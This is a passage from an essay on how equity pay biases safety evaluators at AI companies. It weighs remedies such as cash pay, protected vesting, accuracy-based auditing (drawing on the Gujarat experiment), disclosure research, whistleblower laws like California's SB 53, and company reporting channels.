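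Which group is better depends on what managers do with a warning. If they act on any warning with a one in three chance of being right, the group paid in cash is clearly better. If they ignore any warning with less than a 50% chance, the extra warnings achieve nothing. The participant who raised the objection likewise thought a key question was whether evaluators fail to warn companies or companies fail to listen.

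The same participant described a social version of the objection. Employees may feel some loyalty to evaluators who share their stake, and respect a costly decision more when it comes from one of their own. Separate pay could make evaluators look like rivals. This is plausible, but evaluators feel that loyalty too, and those whom everyone regards as part of the team are also the most exposed to its outlook.

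Another participant thought the whole argument was backwards. In their view, evaluators should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then do what it had agreed in advance to do. They argued that if the outcome depends on how loyal an evaluator seems or how much she sacrificed, the company's process for managing risk is broken. The first participant agreed, but didn't expect that process to work in practice and noted that the right actions are tricky to specify in advance. The first participant still concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash.

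Someone else worried that paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would leave them with no stake in the company's future. Losing that stake would probably matter little, since in the earlier example equity gave the researcher a reason to prefer a delay only when the risk of disaster was above 5%.

### Can the companies afford it?

Young companies often pay in shares because they have little cash. In the 2024 discussion, a participant estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity with cash for a thousand people would cost roughly $600 million a year. Others answered that a successful company can sell more shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds, and that Scholl was asking for this change only for a small group.

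Paying 50 evaluators at those rates would cost about $28 million a year. Anthropic took in that much every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. Pay has probably risen since 2024, but even ten times that cost would be less than two days' revenue.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as equal pay. An employee who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares at 52 cents each, the average exercise price of its early options, would have had about $16 million at the offer price. A colleague who received $100,000 in cash would have had that plus any investment returns. The company could promise to top up her cash whenever the shares rose, but then her pay would again depend on the share price.

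An evaluator who chooses cash risks ending up far poorer than colleagues paid in equity if the company grows fast, though she would end up richer than them if its shares fell. Some good candidates would accept that risk and others would take jobs building models instead, so a switch to cash would also change who applies.

### Who counts as an evaluator?

To pay evaluators in cash instead of equity, a company must decide who counts as an evaluator. One participant thought the most obvious people were company leaders and the safety staff who test models. Another would have felt much more comfortable if no technical or policy employee held equity, because more people could then look at the problem without equity distorting their judgment.

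If only a few roles move to cash pay, others who handle safety findings will still hold equity. Suppose a tester on cash pay finds something alarming, a manager with $15 million in stock condenses it to one slide, and a founder with $20 billion in stock decides what to do. If a delay would lower the share price by 5%, the founder stands to lose $1 billion. The tester's independence helps only if her finding reaches the founder intact and he acts on it.

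A long list of roles costs more and makes it harder to change jobs. Someone who moves from training models to testing them may have to sell her shares, and someone who moves the other way starts to receive them. Scholl's supporters seem right that a company should define who is responsible for judging risk, however it pays those people, because nobody can hold an unnamed group to account.

### Joe Carlsmith's equity

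Scholl asked Joe Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting equity in Anthropic. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, because equity can bias a shareholder's judgment and because even an unbiased shareholder's interests can differ from the world's.

He then separated four questions about what the rule should be.

- **Should nobody at a frontier AI company hold equity?** This would cover the leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. A company that did it alone might lose staff to its rivals.
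- **Should safety staff get cash while everyone else gets equity, with total pay kept comparable?** This is Scholl's proposal, and "comparable" is the difficult word.
- **If neither happens, should companies pay safety staff much less than other staff?** Carlsmith warned that this would make safety work less attractive to people who care about safety and also about money. He thought many strong AI researchers fit that description.
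- **If companies change nothing, should safety staff feel pressure to refuse their equity?** Equity is such a large part of their pay that refusing it means a very large pay cut. The pressure could also fall on all employees instead of only the safety staff.

The last option would work badly as a general policy because informal pressure works best on conscientious people, who would give up their money while less scrupulous colleagues kept theirs. It might still make sense for a few individuals whom the public will need to trust. One participant cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about other employees doing so, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a role where visibly having no stake would matter.

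Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now, partly because of how much he could donate. He guessed that many people with similar values should be glad, on balance, that various Anthropic employees had not refused theirs. He also said he wanted some of the money for himself, for security, for the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and to help his family. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares collapse, to discuss the decision with colleagues and outside friends, and to sell or give up the equity if his view or his role changed.

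This plan is reasonable, but it relies on him to judge whether his own stake has become a problem, and giving it up gets more expensive as the shares rise. He could strengthen the plan by writing down in advance what would make him sell, such as gaining a say over releases, and asking a friend outside the company to hold him to it.

A sceptic in the same discussion wondered whether someone was right for the job if equity could sway their judgment. Scholl replied that it will rarely be obvious that a decision puts human survival at stake, and that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's approach is closer to the sceptic's view. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question may put off a few people who came only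 for the money, but candidates can easily guess the right answer, and even those who answer sincerely acquire equity when they join.

### Keeping the stock but weakening its pull

#### Selling early

Safety staff could sell their shares as soon as they vest and buy investments less closely tied to their employer. In the table above, selling lowers the researcher's expected cost by less than a quarter, because she can't sell the unvested shares she would lose if dismissed. At Anthropic, the lock-up also prevents most sales until 2027.

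Many employees don't want to sell their shares anyway. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that buyers were struggling to find sellers, apparently because many staff thought the company was worth more than its valuation. A company could instead require its safety staff to sell on fixed dates. That would also stop them from delaying reports of a problem until they had sold, which is a danger if they can choose when to sell.

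A diversified fund would also include AI companies, since they make up a large part of the stock market. Scholl conceded that avoiding them all is difficult, but thought the conflict is much more extreme when staff hold shares in their own company, because they have far more influence over its value.

#### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what they are. Politicians use them so that they can't favour companies they own shares in. However, a researcher who puts $6 million of Anthropic shares into a trust knows what is in it until the trustee sells them. For this reason, under American ethics rules an official still has an interest in the original assets until the trustee has disposed of them. The trustee can't sell during a lock-up, and unvested shares can't go into the trust, so a blind trust would not stop most safety staff at Anthropic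 today from knowing what they own.

#### Equity that pays only if AI turns out well

One participant in the cash discussion suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely brought enormous benefits. The choice between the two matters because staff would have even more reason to want the company to win the AI race if only its own success counted.

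A simpler version would pay a fixed sum in ten years unless an independent panel found that one of the company's models had caused a disaster. A delay would then not reduce the researcher's payment. If the sum were $10 million, releasing the model now carried a 1% risk of disaster, and her objection had a one in ten chance of delaying the release, she would gain $10,000 on average by objecting, before counting the risk of dismissal. The company would have to agree on who sits on the panel and what counts as a disaster. The payment would also add no incentive to prevent the worst disasters, which would leave nobody alive to make or receive it.

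Another participant suggested paying evaluators nothing until they had proved that a risk was real, then awarding them a prize. That would exclude anyone without savings, and people who work for nothing often have another source of reward that the company can't see.

Until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed American national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. If a disaster made AI shareholders lose their whole holding and owe the same amount again, the researcher, as a shareholder, would prefer a delay when the risk of disaster was above 2.5%, instead of 5%. The lower threshold is an improvement, but it is still much too high for a disaster that mostly harms other people.

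#### Vesting that survives dismissal

A company could promise that a safety employee's shares will keep vesting if it dismisses her. In the example, this removes $80,000 of the $130,000 cost, more than early sale does. The company pays nothing unless it dismisses someone.

It is hard to decide when the promise should apply. If it excludes people dismissed for misconduct, the company can allege misconduct. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 shows how hard such a claim is for outsiders to check. If the promise covers every dismissal, a researcher who wants to leave has a reason to get herself fired. As a compromise, an outside arbitrator could decide, with the shares vesting on schedule until the ruling. Alternatively, the promise could cover every dismissal but protect only the next twelve months of vesting, worth $2.5 million to the researcher in the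 example.

Neither would have helped Jacob Coxon, because he resigned. A promise that also covered resignations would pay people to leave, although the company may need them to stay and argue.

### Does giving the shares away remove the conflict?

A legally binding pledge to give shares to charity may not make an employee more independent. She can't spend the pledged shares, but she may care about the charity and so still want them to gain value. If she pledges half her shares and the company matches the gift 3 to 1, each $1 of share value yields $0.50 for her and $2 for charity, with $0.50 of that coming from her and $1.50 from the company.

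Her total interest in the share price therefore depends on how much she values a dollar that goes to the charity. If she values it at *a* dollars, each $1 of share value is worth 0.5 + 2*a* dollars to her. Under the later 1-to-1 match on a quarter of a grant, it is worth 0.75 + 0.5*a* dollars.

| What $1 for charity is worth to her | She keeps all the shares | 3-to-1 match on half | 1-to-1 match on a quarter |
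|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 25 cents | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.88 |
| 50 cents | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| $1, as much as her own money | $1.00 | $2.50 | $1.25 |

Under the older match, the pledge weakens an employee's interest in the share price only if she values a dollar for charity at less than 25 cents of her own money. If she values a charity's dollar as much as her own, she cares two and a half times as much about the price as she would if she kept all her shares. If her holding is worth $10 million and the price falls 5%, she loses $250,000 and her charities lose $1 million.

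One Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity accepted that this was a source of bias, but argued that their own shares added little to it. They wanted to fund much the same causes as colleagues who together held vastly more, so they would have nearly as strong an altruistic interest in the company's success even if they owned no shares. If so, paying them in cash instead of shares wouldn't remove that interest. A 5% fall from the offer price would take $5.6 billion from whatever the seven founders plan to support with their own pledges.

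A thoughtful altruist would also count the people a dangerous model might harm, and $1 million for charity seems small compared with even a slight chance of catastrophe. She would therefore be unlikely to knowingly trade safety for donations. But the money could still bias how she reads the evidence, and she may guard against that bias less carefully when the money is for a good cause.

Selling the donated shares as soon as the lock-up allows and investing the proceeds elsewhere would largely fix this. The charities have their own reason to want a quick sale. Transformer notes that potential recipients remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 wiped out money many of them had been counting on.

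### Pay rules for auditors and bank risk staff

American securities rules have long held that an accountant isn't independent if anyone on the audit team, or a member of their immediate family, owns shares in the client. Almost nobody who tests models at Anthropic or OpenAI would qualify as independent by that standard.

The ban on auditors owning shares in their clients did not prevent the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, notes that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. An auditor who owned no shares in a company could still fear losing its business. A safety researcher on a cash salary is in a similar position, and depends on a single employer.

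European banking law regulates what control staff's pay depends on. *Article 92 Remuneration policies*, part of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, requires banks to pay these staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of the results of the business they check. The board's remuneration committee directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, so the executives they may have to contradict don't have the final word on it. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, most of control staff's pay should also be fixed.

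The directive generally requires large banks to pay at least half of any bonus for their most important staff, including the heads of control functions, in shares or similar instruments. But a risk officer with a salary of €300,000 and a bonus of €60,000 would get €30,000 in shares, about 8% of her total pay, compared with about two-thirds for the AI researchers in the 2024 estimate.

An AI company could pay safety staff mainly in salary and let a board committee decide what their leaders earn. Choosing what to reward staff for is harder. Ideally, the company would reward evaluators for being right. If it rewards them for each flaw they find, they may report trivial ones, and if it rewards them for finishing before the launch date, they may stop looking.

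### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of rewarding accuracy comes from pollution control in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

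All sides agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules that changed four things at once.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
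- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

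The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules, which showed how much the auditors there had been hiding. Many of those auditors' reports put soot and dust in the air just below the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

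Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once.

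The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and her co-authors thought some would fail alone. For instance, a flat fee does little if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor. The evidence that the accuracy bonus helped is weaker, because although reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when the bonus began, something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected checks.

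#### What would carry over to an AI company?

The auditors' main problem was dishonesty, and the new rules rewarded honest reporting. If safety staff sincerely misread results in their employer's favour, changing their incentives may help less. In the valuation experiments described earlier, agents paid a flat fee slanted their private estimates too, even though accurate estimates would have earned them more.

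Repeating safety tests may be more useful. A company could have a second team repeat a random fifth of them, without telling the first team which ones, and compare the results. That would catch careless or slanted measurements. It wouldn't settle whether three dangerous answers in twenty are too many, because no one can measure what the right limit is.

Employees also can't be as independent of the company as the Gujarat auditors were of the plants. The company hires them, and would normally design the checks on their work and pay their bonuses. Even outside employment and pay may not be enough, since some of the New York Fed's examiners hesitated to press Goldman Sachs, which neither employed nor paid them.

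### Why disclosure alone can backfire

Disclosure is easier than any of these reforms, because the company only has to tell readers of a safety assessment that the people who wrote it own company stock. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest works. Students worked in pairs to estimate the value of jars of coins. One student, the estimator, saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. The other, the adviser, examined the jar closely and sent the estimator a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some pairs of the second kind,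 a note in large type told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimator | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled how much advisers exaggerated. Estimators may have discounted the advice a little more, but not nearly enough to make up for this, so their errors grew. Estimators also seemed to earn less and advisers more, though chance could explain those differences.

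Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. They explored both reasons further in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Students in the coin experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes accidentally closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by using local house prices, which advisers could judge fairly well. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those with a disclosed one suggested $255,000, even though each had to write out the disclosure by hand.

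Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when advisers have reputations to protect or when clients can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser had lied, for example because the suggestion fell outside the range of possible values. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the point applies well to AI safety, where a lenient reading of an ambiguous test is rarely a provable lie. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers reputations in a coin-jar experiment and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse.

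Managers at an AI company would learn nothing new from disclosure of safety staff's stock, since they own stock too. Disclosure would be more useful to outsiders if companies published each safety team's typical holdings, because researchers could then study whether teams with larger stakes give more lenient ratings. A standard sentence at the end of every safety assessment would be much less useful, and Cain and Banker warn that relying on such statements can displace efforts to reduce the conflict of interest itself.

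## What laws, reporting channels and outside reviews protect those who object?

In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers asked AI companies to promise four things.

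- The company will not forbid criticism of its risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
- Current and former staff will have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Staff may also raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

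Companies have most reason to resist the last promise, because no firm wants each employee deciding which of its secrets the public needs. The signers therefore added the condition that people should use a good anonymous process first once one exists, but should stay free to go public until then. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explained that the principles should let someone deal with a concern without having to trust the company alone to handle it.

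The letter also said that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and a reckless release may not break any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that American federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when government employees make them. Most states, though not New York, protect private employees only if they report a violation of the law.

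### A release that breaks only the company's own policy

Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco learns that her company will release a model on Friday without finishing a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The company's published safety policy requires that test. She thinks the release violates the policy, but she doesn't know of any statute it violates.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a public agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. By itself, it would not help an employee who reports that her company broke its own voluntary policy, because a company can usually do that without breaking the law.

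#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, a developer that breaks its framework therefore breaks California law, and the law protects any employee who reports the violation with reasonable cause.

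So if the policy the evaluator has in mind is part of the published framework, she is wrong that no statute applies. She might keep quiet simply because she doesn't know this. To help prevent that, the law requires companies to tell the staff it covers about their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing every year.

In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large developer, because few companies disclose how much computing power they use. Anthropic's revenue is now far above the revenue threshold, and its models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold.

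SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but under much stricter conditions. Only "covered employees" qualify, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes most safety staff, though a court may have to decide. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

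If a criminal gang used a model to steal $2 billion, the loss would be large enough, but the danger would not count because people were directing the model. A risk that 49 people will die is too small to count. LawAI worries that such a high threshold will discourage reports, because nobody can predict how many people a new kind of failure would hurt. One advocate of broader rules complained to the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had narrowed the protections to certain staff and certain threats.

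SB 53 does not protect contractors. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors from the bill among its amendments. Companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find them.

An employee can take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. She can also report a legal violation to other government agencies. The list does not include journalists or METR, the outside evaluator at the centre of OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

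#### What could she win?

A dismissed employee usually struggles to prove why her employer dismissed her. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

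SB 53 makes such cases easier to win. According to the text of the statute on FindLaw, a covered employee has to show only that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. (An objection about child safety would probably fall outside the catastrophic-risk rule, so this would not have helped the executive unless she had also reported a breach of law.)

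A judge can also issue a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to think the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues. Such an order may be the most valuable part of the statute for someone with unvested stock. The researcher in the earlier examples has $4 million of equity left to vest, at $2.5 million a year, so all of it would vest if a judge kept her in her job during a two-year lawsuit.

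The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial amount for a large AI company. Anthropic took in about that much every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of a lawsuit, with damages and legal fees, is a much stronger deterrent.

#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass. The protections were still only proposals when Sayidali and her co-authors wrote in August. On 5 November a coalition was calling on the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Any bill that the present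 Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to any member of Congress, and the bill has no threshold of 50 casualties. But according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the danger counts only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Nobody knows what a court would consider appropriate, so a company could point to almost any response and argue that the employee had no protection.

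The evaluator would have difficulty using this bill. Skipping a required test looks like a failure to respond, but she needs the results of that test to show that the model is dangerous. She would have to argue that releasing the model without those results was itself a danger. She also couldn't rely on the breach of California law, because the bill covers only violations of federal law.

If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether such remedies include unvested equity. If her salary were $400,000 and the case took two years, twice her lost salary would be $1.6 million, well short of the $4 million of stock she forfeited. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly and to allow temporary orders like California's. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's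 worldwide revenue. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine on that revenue alone would be about $330 million.

Congress could also weaken the protection she already has. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, would ban retaliation against AI whistleblowers. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). California requires companies to follow their frameworks. If Congress overrode that rule without a similar replacement, the evaluator would once again be reporting only a broken promise.

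#### European whistleblower rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, whereas California's SB 53 does not, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice for doing this, which includes writing and following a safety framework. Skipping a test that the framework requires would therefore be good evidence that the company had broken the AI Act, even though the framework itself isn't law. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

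European law comes closest to the fourth promise in the Right to Warn letter. It protects an employee who goes public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. The evaluator could use that protection if she worked in Dublin or Paris. If she worked in San Francisco, she could still report to the EU's AI Office, but European law would do little to reverse a dismissal there.

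Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. British law has long protected workers who, in the public interest, reveal a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger involves nothing illegal.

| Law | Would it protect the evaluator's report? |
|---|---|
| California's general law alone | Probably not, because a company may break its own policy |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the policy is part of a large developer's published framework |
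| Federal bill, if passed as drafted | Only if she reasonably believes there is a specific danger that the company has failed to address |
| EU directive | Probably, if she works in the EU and the breach also suggests a breach of the AI Act |

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against legislation containing whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic supported SB 53.

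### Reporting a concern inside the company

Most people who report wrongdoing tell their employer first. An internal report can get a problem fixed before a release that is only days away, which a letter to the attorney general probably can't.

Reporting internally first also carries more risk. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that studies and supports AI whistleblowers, cites figures from the US securities regulator. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, and people who had done so made up 95% of the documented retaliation cases. If the same 75% applied to everyone who reported, those who went to their employer first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because successful whistleblowers may not be typical.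 The difference is partly because a company can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

#### Three companies' policies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Full policy, revised January 2026 | Covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy only | None as of November 2025; Alphabet's general code of conduct applies |
| Who receives a report | The compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer | No public procedure for AI safety concerns |
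| Way around that person | Staff may go directly to regulators or Congress | The company's president, if the report concerns the officer | No public procedure for AI safety concerns |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden by Alphabet's general code |

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about an earlier version, and OpenAI fully or partly addressed eight, according to a press report that AIWI quotes. The new version makes clear that the compliance team handles reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the old policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person reporting.

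OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells temporary and contract workers to take a concern to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

Anthropic's policy fits the evaluator's case almost exactly, because it covers suspected breaches of the company's own safety rules. She could report the skipped test anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. When Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, her report would have gone to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the president, Daniela Amodei, if it was about Kaplan. Both are founders, and Amodei's brother is the chief executive. They have more money at stake in a release than almost anyone else, though they may well take such reports seriously. In an online discussion of an earlier version of the process, one participant wanted a way to report to a board member outside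 the Amodei family.

SB 53 now requires a large developer to share anonymous reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director a report accuses. The developer must also update the person who made the report every month. The board may not see a report until long after the release it concerns, but managers know that it will eventually see what they did.

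Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to assess. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public whistleblowing policy there (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). DeepMind's staff may have good internal channels, but outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, can't check.

#### Does anyone use them?

None of the six companies rated in AIWI's *AI Companies* publishes how many reports it receives, what it does about them or how often the people who report face retaliation. Anthropic has come closest. During a review by METR, it informally shared some information about how its reporting system is used, and its policy commits it to internal and external checks of whether the system works.

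Such figures would be useful, even though they are hard to interpret. If the share of reports made anonymously rises from half to nine-tenths in a year, staff have probably become more afraid, regardless of the total number of reports.

AIWI also examined six publicly known cases of AI whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. These cases may not be typical, because people whose companies fix the problem quietly rarely become known, and neither do most people who are ignored.

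Anonymity offers little protection in small teams. If only four people saw that a test was unfinished, a manager who receives an anonymous report about it has a one in four chance of guessing who wrote it. SB 53 doesn't stop the company from trying to identify the writer. An Anthropic employee acknowledged this problem in the online discussion and said the company could do little about it beyond promising not to retaliate.

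SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

### Independent advice

These rules are complicated enough that an employee may need a lawyer before she says anything. The law protects her if she tells the attorney general that her company broke its framework, but probably not if she tells a reporter. The company's lawyers can't advise her, because they work for the company.

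Whistleblowers can pay for legal advice more easily in some fields than in others. The US securities regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, so lawyers will often work for a share of the award. SB 53 offers no such reward. A court can order the company to pay a whistleblower's legal fees, but only if she sues and wins.

Specialist groups fill part of this gap. AIWI supports individual whistleblowers and campaigns for better policies. When it asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, urges people to be very careful about using a company's internal channels. California's attorney general also runs a hotline that refers callers to the appropriate agency.

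Objecting doesn't have to end a career in the field. According to AIWI, two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. But both had left OpenAI before they signed, and competitors may be more willing to hire a critic of OpenAI than a critic of the whole industry.

### When nobody inside objects

All these protections help someone who has already decided that something is wrong. They limit what contracts can forbid and reduce the expected loss from dismissal (*q*·*U* in the earlier formula), but they don't reduce the loss from a lower share price (*p*·*d*·*V*).

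They do nothing about self-serving bias, cognitive capture or selection, which reduce the number of people who want to object in the first place.

Outside evaluators can catch some of the dangers that staff miss. Suppose a company makes ten dangerous decisions and its staff object to six. If outsiders independently notice 40% of the other four, the number that nobody notices falls from 4 to 2.4 on average. But if the outsiders see only the results that staff choose to show them, they may notice hardly any of those four.

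#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator tries to solve that problem by working inside the company while another organisation pays her. According to Korbak and colleagues, Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. After OpenAI dismissed them, the three researchers feared that the company would use their case to justify ending its work with METR or giving outsiders much narrower access. OpenAI has said it still intends to bring evaluators in.

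Anthropic has also accepted embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will do this whether or not other companies do, but will adopt the rest of the *Pacing the Frontier* agenda only if the whole industry does. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so it is a natural first step for a company.

Anthropic's safety policy also provides for outside review of its risk reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which summarises the February 2026 version, reviewers should have relevant expertise, no major conflicts of interest, and access to the reports with few redactions. These reviewers can check the company's reasoning, and an evaluator embedded in the company could also check whether a report left something out.

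Like the New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs, embedded evaluators may hesitate to press a company whose cooperation they need. Federal law authorized the examiners' work, but evaluators at AI companies usually have no legal right to be there. A company that dislikes their findings can end the arrangement without accusing anyone of misconduct.

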